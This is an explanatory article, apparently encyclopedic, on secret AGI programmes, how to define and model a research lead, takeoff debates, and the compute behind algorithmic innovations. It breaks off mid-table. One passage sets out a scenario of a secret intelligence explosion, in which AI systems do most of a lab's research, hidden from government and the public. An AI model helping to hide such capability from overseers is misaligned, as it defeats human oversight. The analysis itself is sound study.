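# Unpublished AGI research programmes and how far ahead they could be

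## What an unpublished AGI programme is, and what being ahead means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The best-known attempts to build one are by large companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell access to their models, so outsiders can test them. Other groups pursue the same goal but publish little or nothing. Some of these groups start from their own theory of how intelligence works and may come to believe that it has put them years ahead of everyone else.

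Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as AGI. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, from the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, defines it as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Present language models arguably meet this definition. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). A claim to be two years ahead on AGI therefore means little unless the claimant says which tasks the system can do.

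Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For a language model the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

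A first-principles programme starts from a theory of how intelligence works rather than mainly enlarging existing language models. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, first described in 2000, is one of the purest examples. It is an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter published all of it, but no computer can carry out the exact calculation.

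An unpublished programme is a research effort whose methods and results outsiders cannot read or test, whether or not they know it exists. A company that secretly trained a very large but conventional language model would be running an unpublished programme, even though the work involved no new theory. First-principles work can also be fully public, as AIXI is.

### From open papers to closed reports

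For most of the 2010s, AI researchers published their methods, including those who worked for companies. *Attention Is All You Need*, published by a team at Google in 2017, described the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all present language models, in enough detail for rivals to build one. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for some months, citing the risk of misuse. A year later it did not release the weights of GPT-3 (the trained values of its parameters), but its paper still listed the model's size, number of layers, mixture of training data and training compute.

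The break came with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, trained to predict the next token and then adjusted with human feedback, and reported a long series of exam results. It withheld the architecture, including the model's size, and the hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Readers therefore cannot fill in N or D in the formula above for GPT-4, although they can for GPT-3 from its paper.

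The leading laboratories still keep their methods private. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases that month from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all closed-weight, meaning that customers can send the models requests over the internet but cannot download them. Silence about methods is therefore a much weaker clue to a hidden programme than it used to be.

### Three kinds of closure

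A group is most closed when nobody outside knows it exists. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum used only openly published information, so they treat their count of projects as a lower bound. They found many projects that GCRI had missed in its first survey three years earlier, but a group that left no public traces would be missing from both surveys.

In other cases, outsiders know the group exists but not what methods it uses. Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is the usual example. Outsiders can often learn who works at such a company and how much money it has raised, but they can't tell whether its ideas work.

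A laboratory can also use methods that are known, at least in outline, and withhold its best model. Laboratories do this routinely, mostly for short periods. Google presented Gemini 4 Carbon as its strongest model on 28 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and opened it to developers and consumers on 10 November. In the two weeks between, only cybersecurity professionals in a Google programme could use it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. Anthropic restricts access by customer. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

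Sometimes outsiders learn of an unpublished model only from what someone did with it. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computing, and credited a "non-public Anthropic model" running inside its own system. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reported that Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that the model was Fable 5.2. The same article cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the speed of its AI progress, though the estimate has many uncertainties. If it is roughly right, a laboratory can benefit a good deal from a model before releasing it.

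An organisation can be closed in more than one of these ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold training details and hold models back, so an outsider comparing a private group with the known laboratories has only partial knowledge of either.

### What a lead is

A lead is calendar time: how long it takes until a second group reaches the same capability, by its own work or by copying. Let t(A) be the date on which group A first has some capability, and t(B) the date on which another group B has it. Then

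lead of A = min t(B) − t(A)

where the minimum runs over every other group in the world. Points on a test are a different quantity. A gap of ten points may take rivals two months to close in a fast year and far longer in a slow one.

A programme can be ahead in ideas, in working systems, or in usable power, meaning the ability to run a system at a scale that changes what its owner can do. Charles Babbage was ahead only in ideas. In the 1830s he designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose programmable computer made of gears. Nobody finished a working program-controlled computer until the 1940s, and Konrad Zuse, who completed one in Berlin in 1941, had started without having heard of Babbage. Babbage's lead in ideas was about a century, but he never completed the engine, so he had no lead in working systems and got no useful calculations from it.

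A small AGI group could be in the same position. It might have the right theory of learning but lack the chips to train a system that proves it, or have one such system but lack the compute to run the thousands of copies needed to have a large effect. When such a group says it is ahead, the listener has to ask whether it means in theory, in trained systems or in computing power.

### Why a group cannot measure its own lead

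A group's lead depends on when the next group reaches the same capability. Suppose a private group reaches some capability in January 2027 and understands its own system perfectly. If the next group gets there in December 2028, the lead is 23 months. If another private group, unknown to the first, gets there in March 2027, the lead is two months. The first group's own records would be the same in both cases, so it can't determine its lead from them alone.

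Because the formula uses the earliest rival date, it is also likely to overstate a group's lead when some rivals are unknown. Adding a rival to the list can make that date earlier but never later, so a group that compares itself only with known rivals, and judges them correctly, gets an upper limit on its lead. Any count of AGI projects from public information is a lower bound, so every estimate of a lead based on such a count has this bias. A lead is also only a forecast until the second group arrives, because all the rivals' dates are still in the future when the first group gets there.

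Visible effects can reveal a rival's capabilities if the rival sells what it builds. For example, a system that could do any remote job would probably affect the labour market. But the group can't rely on such effects to detect a rival that is keeping quiet for the same reasons as the group.

A common yardstick would remove part of the problem, and OpenAI proposed one in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal training curves and asked other companies to adopt a shared measure based on perplexity, according to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

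perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI offered the measure as a way to follow progress and help pace it.

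Perplexity is attractive for comparing laboratories because a developer could report one number without revealing how it got there. The numbers are comparable only if everyone uses the same test text and corrects for differences in how they split it into tokens. A first-principles system that does not assign probabilities to text would have no perplexity to report, and a group that keeps its existence secret would not report one.

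### The public frontier in early December 2026

A private group can compare itself with the best models that outsiders can test. In early December 2026, these are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. All four came out within ten days of one another.

Which of them is first depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines nine evaluations into an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Neon scores 61 on that index, one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2, by Zvi's account, while Astra and Fable are level on a rival index from the research group Epoch AI. The order is different again on Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. The table lists TecAdmin's release dates with the Arena places and scores for 23–29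 November from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Release | Arena, overall | Arena, front-end coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 8th (1502) | 1st (1822) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 1st (1527) | 4th (1769) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | outside the top ten | 7th (1761) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | 3rd (1512) | 5th (1765) |

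Arena votes measure what people prefer rather than the most a model can do, and several of these differences are within the margin of error. The newest notable release, Step 5 from the Chinese company StepFun, came out on 1 December and scores 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to IT之家. That is well below the four models in the table.

The conditions of a test can matter as much as the choice of test. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, which then led the Artificial Analysis index, scored 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. Fable 5.2's lead also depends on its top setting, and one step down it ties with its rivals at 62, according to Zvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in software adapted to OpenAI's features, and 70.3%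 in the standard software that the test's organisers use for every developer. A private group that tested its own system with carefully fitted tools, and a public model without them, could get a gap of that size from the tools alone and mistake it for a lead.

The comparison also becomes outdated quickly. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November. A group that had concluded in September that it was ahead of every public model would have had to repeat the comparison by December.

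A secretive group could not get a full score on the Artificial Analysis index by itself. About 60% of the index now relies on private questions or withheld answers, to prevent developers from training on the test, so the group would have to let an outsider run its system or mark its answers.

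## Theory: could a small group get years ahead?

Estimates of how long a private group's lead could last have to start from theory, because the group cannot measure its own lead and outsiders cannot test what it has built. Researchers have argued about this since before today's language models existed, usually as a debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI is an AI far better than people at nearly everything. Some researchers expect takeoff to be short and to happen inside one small group, while others expect it to last for years and involve a whole industry.

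To be years ahead, a group must find something its rivals lack, and the rivals must then take years to find it themselves or copy it. Most writing on takeoff is about the first condition.

### The case for a sudden breakthrough

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated takeoff on a blog with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden growth in ability.

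Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, took the first nuclear reactor as an example. Physicists built it in a squash court at the University of Chicago by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that one split causes. While k is below 1, a single split leads in the end to

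1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

splits in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit. Each new layer raised k only slightly, but the layer that took it past 1 started a chain reaction that could sustain itself.

For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected a jump when an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do, because it could then work on improving itself. One group could get far ahead only if this loop ran inside a single project. If thousands of firms bought one another's tools, k could pass 1 for the whole industry without putting any one firm far in front.

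Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that a small addition to the right design can bring ability in many fields at once. He made this argument in a 2013 paper on the returns to investing in intelligence, and again in a written debate about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of the human brain, yet only humans can build a nuclear power station. An AI group might find such an addition through luck or good theory, but the comparison with evolution does not show whether other groups would then need years to find it too.

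The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the position of the leading project in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described progress with a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If takeoff lasts only days, two projects are unlikely to be going through it at the same time, so a lead of a few months could be decisive because it would let the first project finish alone. If takeoff lasts decades, rivals have time to catch up.

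### A simple core of intelligence

More recently, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI could work on the same principles as the brain, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack and nobody has yet found. His argument closely fits first-principles programmes.

His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which holds less than 800 megabytes, and people have learned farming, physics and computing with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but the theories contradict one another and none has produced a useful AI. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm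 that nobody has written down. The size of the genome limits how long that algorithm can be, but not how hard it is to find. Even the length limit is loose, because 800 megabytes would be an enormous program.

Byrnes guesses that a system with the right algorithm could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute that went into training language models in 2022. He compares it with GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 used. In practice he expects researchers to have perhaps ten H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and to train a system to adult human level in a couple of weeks. In two weeks, ten of them could do about 1.2 × 10²² operations, so his guesses about hardware and training time are roughly consistent with his guess about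 compute.

He also expects the new method to need only zero to 30 person-years of work, and at most about two calendar years, to get from its first impressive results to ASI. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to ASI. The difference comes from how the systems learn. Language models quickly reach a high level by imitating human text, but then have trouble going beyond what people already know. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but he says taking it far beyond that took very little more.

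If *Foom & Doom 1* is right about this, the method would look like a minor branch of research until shortly before it succeeded. Until then, language models would do better at almost everything people pay for, and even the group might not know how close it was.

Byrnes offers little defence of two of his premises in the essay. He states that language models will never reach ASI but says he will not argue for it there, and he refers readers to earlier work for the low compute requirement. He also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like code editors. METR's rough estimate of how much Anthropic's internal models speed up the company's progress suggests that language models are already more useful than that. If they helped to find the new algorithm, the advantage would go to the groups with the best models and the most chips to run them on.

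A lead of years would not follow even if every premise were true. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train an ASI once the method was known, because it would need so little hardware. He considers researchers who work on toy models and publish their results most likely to find the method, so most of the steps before the last one would be public. He also considers a group that keeps its algorithms secret, gets well ahead and uses the time for safety tests, but he expects this to slow takeoff by months at best.

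### Would somebody else have found it already?

AI attracts billions of dollars and a great many researchers, so it might seem unlikely that they have all missed an algorithm this powerful. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he lists some exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize for a proof. Nobody had proved it when he wrote, but the proof might still turn out to be short.

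The suitcase and the bat are weak comparisons because few people were looking for them. The Riemann hypothesis is a closer match, because mathematicians have searched hard for a proof. Their search shows that a long search can fail, but not that the answer will be simple when someone finds it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives more weight to how many people have searched a field. In a discussion that followed his debate with Yudkowsky, published by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he said that small ideas rarely have a large effect without much more work. The more people have searched, the more confident he is that doing much better will take many separate pieces of work, and large rewards usually attract more searchers. He thinks the Wright brothers could get ahead because the first aeroplanes were worth so little that few others were trying to build them.

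Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied in the same discussion that even a perfectly efficient market can miss a fact that nobody has discovered. If physics had made nuclear weapons simple enough, he argued, one academic could have developed them quietly, much as Andrew Wiles worked in secret for seven years on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles succeeded, but his project built on published mathematics. He started only after Ken Ribet had shown that proving another conjecture would be enough to prove the theorem.

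Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered with a base rate. If one technology in twenty had made a sudden jump, he would start with a 5% chance that AGI would do the same, and would raise it only for a specific reason, such as the new physics behind the atomic bomb. He saw no such reason in AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also concludes that large jumps in technology are rare, then examines reasons AGI might be an exception. Bensinger thought the human brain was reason enough to treat AGI as an exception, since general intelligence had already transformed the world once.

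Shah and Bensinger disagree mainly about whether general intelligence is different in kind from what neural networks already do. If it is, thousands of researchers have been searching in the wrong place, so their failure to find it is only weak evidence that it does not exist. Otherwise, a private group is looking for improvements in the same field as very large companies.

### Small improvements and weaker versions

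Hanson argues against a large lead on the grounds that progress comes from many sources. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes his view as various people improving various technologies over decades. Firms publish papers, sell products and hire one another's staff, so most of what any firm uses came from somewhere else. Hanson expected the first AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which the article describes as less likely now, but his point about shared improvements does not depend on this.

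The argument that a small group could not get years ahead depends on its private improvements being small compared with what is available to everyone. A group that keeps its own work secret can still read what others publish. But the leading laboratories now publish much less than they did, so a small group outside them has less to draw on.

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds a very good one. He thinks this weaker system would already transform the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A private group with a better design would then be competing against rivals who already had powerful AI.

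Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first, but not that their effects are nearly as large as those of the finished system. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs will not necessarily have 95% of the finished system's ability or effect. In their 2021 debate, he told Christiano that an hour before the Chicago reactor became critical, the pile was almost critical but produced hardly any power. He also asked which earlier cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. Christiano grants that nuclear weapons are a large exception to his rule. He finds the comparison with chimpanzees weak, because AI developers are selecting for usefulness and evolution was not.

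They disagree about how much an almost complete system can do. Yudkowsky's examples show that a small step can make a large difference in ability, but not that it gives a long lead. For example, a rival whose nuclear pile is almost critical is only an hour behind.

In a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He gave less than a 10% chance to a powerful AI appearing almost from nowhere, which was lower than his earlier estimate.

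In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied Christiano's argument to Byrnes's brain-like AI. He expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. A developer with a large cluster could run such a version long before anyone made it work on a gaming graphics card, and could combine it with a language model. He therefore expects someone to automate much of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before superintelligence could run on a small machine.

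Greenblatt also disputes the lesson from AlphaZero. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved its Go playing by two to four standard deviations, measured across human players. Going from a skilled human to far above the best, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations in his example, would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the level of top humans. If that slower rate applied throughout, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

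Another comment in the same discussion gives a biological argument for gradual progress. Evolution keeps only changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm must have developed from many separately useful parts. Another commenter replied that engineers may copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. A steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place, even though the earlier engines it developed from all worked.

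Byrnes answers that weaker versions will exist, but that they will do nothing impressive that language models cannot already do until the design is almost finished. He doubts that developers could improve language models much by adding parts of the brain's design, because he thinks they already know about all the useful parts except the cortex. Greenblatt replies that the core of a language model might fit in a 30-page guide, but that reaching today's models still took years of work. They disagree about whether a half-finished version would already be useful. If it would, large laboratories could overtake the inventor by running it on more chips, but only if they knew how it worked.

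### A model of the waiting time

A simple model shows how much these disagreements matter for the length of a lead. Suppose that 20 groups are working independently and that each needs a single insight. For any one group the time until it finds the insight is random, with an average of 40 years, and the chance of success in the coming month never changes. This is an exponential waiting time. With n groups and an average wait of m years each,

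expected time to the first success = m/n = 40/20 = 2 years

expected further time to the second = m/(n − 1) = 40/19 ≈ 2.1 years

So a single hard insight gives an average lead of about two years, even with 19 competent rivals. But the lead has a 21% chance of lasting less than six months and a 9% chance of lasting more than five years.

If success takes one insight and many groups are looking for it, the average lead is about as long as the average wait for the first success, so an insight that is harder for everyone to find gives its discoverer a longer lead. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the new method would probably take 5 to 25 years. If the expected wait for the first success were 15 years, the average lead over 19 rivals would be nearly 16 years.

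Now suppose that the idea can leak. Let λ be the average number of leaks per year, and assume for the moment that a rival can copy the idea immediately. Then

expected lead = 1 / ((n − 1)/m + λ)

With one leak a year, the average lead falls from 2.1 years to 1/(19/40 + 1) ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months. In the example where the insight takes the whole field 15 years to find, the average lead is 0.94 years. At this leak rate, it stays below one year however hard the original discovery was.

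Copying takes time in practice. If a rival needed six months after the leak to rebuild the system, the average lead in the example with 20 groups would rise from 0.68 to 0.98 years.

The lead is much shorter if AGI needs many steps. Suppose each group works alone through 25 steps in order, and the waiting time for each step is exponential with the same average. Long and short waits partly cancel out, so the groups finish much closer together. If the first success is still expected at year two, each group needs about three years on average, and the average lead is about 0.21 years, or 11 weeks. The table gives the average lead for different numbers of steps, with the first success expected at year two and no leaks.

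| Steps each group must complete | Average lead of the first group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years |
| 5 | 0.6 years |
| 25 | 0.2 years |

Adding one leak a year to the 25-step case shortens the lead only slightly, to about 0.18 years, because a rival is likely to finish before a leak happens.

Hanson's world is closer to one in which the groups also share each step as soon as anyone completes it. Suppose they share the first 24 steps and the winner keeps only the 25th secret. For the winner to finish at year two, each step must take a single group 1.6 years on average. The winner's lead over the other 19 groups is then 1.6/19 ≈ 0.08 years, or about a month.

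Leads are shorter than the model predicts because real groups are not independent. They read the same papers and buy the same chips, so a new result or a cheaper chip can bring the insight within reach of several groups at once. Differences in ability make leads longer. If one group were as likely to succeed as the other 19 combined, and the first success were still expected at year two, its lead would average four years if it won. A private group may believe it is in this position, but a quick success is also a sign that the problem was easier than people thought, for its rivals too.

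In the model, the lead shrinks to a tenth if AGI takes 25 steps instead of one insight, and a yearly leak cuts a single-insight lead to a third. A group could therefore get several years ahead only if AGI depends on a few hard insights and those insights stay secret. Theory cannot establish how many insights AGI needs, but experiments on algorithms can test whether past advances worked on small computers.

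### How long the secret would last

The leak rate depends partly on how many people know the idea. If each has a 2% chance per year of passing it on, a group of 50 leaks about once a year, which gives the lead of 0.68 years above. A group of five leaks about once in ten years and has an average lead of 1.7 years, while a group of 500 has an average lead of about five weeks. The 2% is only an illustration, but a small group has an advantage in keeping a secret because fewer people could leak it. In the discussion published by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky also doubted that large teams have much of an advantage in research, because core research teams often do not grow well beyond about 50 people.

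The simplest way for an idea to leave a group is for someone who knows it to change jobs. California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Trade secret law can stop departing researchers from taking files, but it is much harder to stop them from using what they have understood. Rivals who suspect that a group has found something can also try to hire its staff. Simple ideas are especially easy to pass on. If Greenblatt is right that 30 pages could convey the core of a language model, a few conversations might be enough to convey a simpler idea.

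Spies are a separate risk because they can steal ideas even if all the staff stay loyal. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that an AGI project might hide its progress from the public but probably not from China's government. It compares this with the Manhattan Project, which kept its work on the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy extends a lead only if it keeps the work from groups able to build the same thing.

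In the same article, Daniel Kokotajlo gives the main argument that secrets could last longer in future. He expects laboratories to use AI systems for much of their own research, so fewer people will have to know what is happening. He thinks the existence of the first AGI could remain secret for some months, known only to a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff. He guesses that laboratories already announce frontier capabilities three to nine months after first achieving them. This delay does not measure a laboratory's lead over others, because two laboratories can have the same unannounced capability at the same time.

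AI workers have some advantages for a secretive employer. They cannot take a job with a competitor, and the employer can record everything they write and delete their memories after each task. A handful of researchers could direct thousands of them and produce as much as a large company, with no more leaks than you would expect from so few people. But an AI worker is also a file, and a thief who copies it gets a trained system that can do the research, which is more than any departing employee could take.

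If AI systems did most of the research on their successors, each generation could speed up work on the next. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. A company might keep one secret because rivals who learned of it could work harder, and a government could shut the project down or take control of it. The company could sell older models to pay for the work and keep the newest for its own research. Employees who raised the alarm might struggle to convince anyone, since people have heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

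Such a project would also face practical obstacles. It would need very large data centres, which are visible from the air and use a lot of electricity, and investors may want evidence before they provide billions of dollars. However, a data centre that serves customers looks the same as one that runs secret research, so seeing one is only limited evidence of a secret project.

A secret intelligence explosion could greatly increase a leader's advantage in ability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose a company reaches the point where AI does most of its research six months before its nearest rival, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point, the company will have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rival's research then speeds up in the same way, it will reach each later level six months after the leader did, unless the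 leader uses its advantage to hold the rival back.

A small first-principles programme of the kind Byrnes describes would have fewer of these problems. It could stay hidden more easily than any large laboratory because it would need no visible data centre and little outside money, and perhaps only five people would understand the method. But it would also have the least protection if the idea got out, because rivals would need only a few chips to copy it. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to have enough chips to do so.

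## Experiments: do new ideas need large computers?

A small group would have to find a better method with only a few chips, then show that it still works in larger systems. The history of language models gives some evidence about both steps, because researchers have published the computing resources their experiments used, and others have repeated some of the comparisons.

### What past innovations cost

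Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He started with two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and their direct predecessors. He listed the methods their developers used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each method, he then added up the FLOP used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

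The table gives some of his figures, with the time the same work would take at full speed on ten H100s, the hardware in Byrnes's forecast. Real training runs operate well below full speed, so the work would actually take perhaps two or three times as long.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 hours |
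| RMSNorm (keeps signals in the network at a steady size) | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 hours |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run a transformer) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 17 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (how large to make a model) | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| Multi-token prediction (guessing several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 15 months |

Barnett found that a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. The transformer, the most important of them, was among those that needed the least compute.

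Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they rearrange a calculation without changing its answer, so nobody has to train a whole model to check them. Some of these still need a lot of hardware. One team tested its method for spreading a model over many chips on the equivalent of about 480 H100s, which a small group would not have.

The experiments are also getting larger. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and each of the eight innovations from 2024 took at least 69 times as much as the transformer. If the trend continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would take ten H100s about three years at full speed. But people who have many chips tend to use them, and Barnett thinks researchers with fewer would have found ways to test the same ideas with less compute.

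His totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work showing that the methods still worked in bigger models. A private group would have to pay for both. He also had no access to innovations inside closed laboratories and did not cover training after pretraining.

### How much of the gain depended on scale

An idea can take little compute to find but still need a large computer to become very useful. In 2017 the transformer was a better system for machine translation. Three years later OpenAI trained GPT-3 with more than 7,000 times as much compute as all the original transformer experiments combined.

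Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. Most of the parts made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and the standard optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, was 1.67 times as efficient as an older one. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9.

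They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before 2017, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. They measured loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α says how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The compute that an LSTM needs, divided by what a transformer needs for the same loss, therefore grows in proportion to

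C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold in small runs and 29-fold in larger ones. Extending the lines gives about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The estimated total gain from better algorithms by 2023 is 3,360-fold. Two scale-dependent innovations, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

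The 3,360 figure is very uncertain. The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation over about five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations still made up most of the gain in each case. LSTMs might also do better if researchers spent as many years tuning them as they have spent tuning transformers.

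Later commentators mostly accept the importance of scale. In August 2026, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, argued that Gundlach and colleagues had, if anything, understated it. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which this gain grows with compute, reaching about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and about 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence for a bias towards large scales conclusive. That is fair for the comparison between the transformer and the LSTM, but too strong for AI methods in general, because so few innovations have been carefully tested at several sizes.

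Byrnes was more critical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. He points out that Gundlach and colleagues left out the methods that let models read long documents, yet explained nearly all of the earlier estimate, so some of their numbers are probably too high. He agrees with their main point, though he says he has never trained a language model. None of these three responses repeated the experiments.

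### How small tests mislead

The Chinchilla scaling laws show how hard it can be to see a scale-dependent innovation in a small test. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the newer rule saves:

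| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute needed under the 2020 rule, relative to the 2022 rule |
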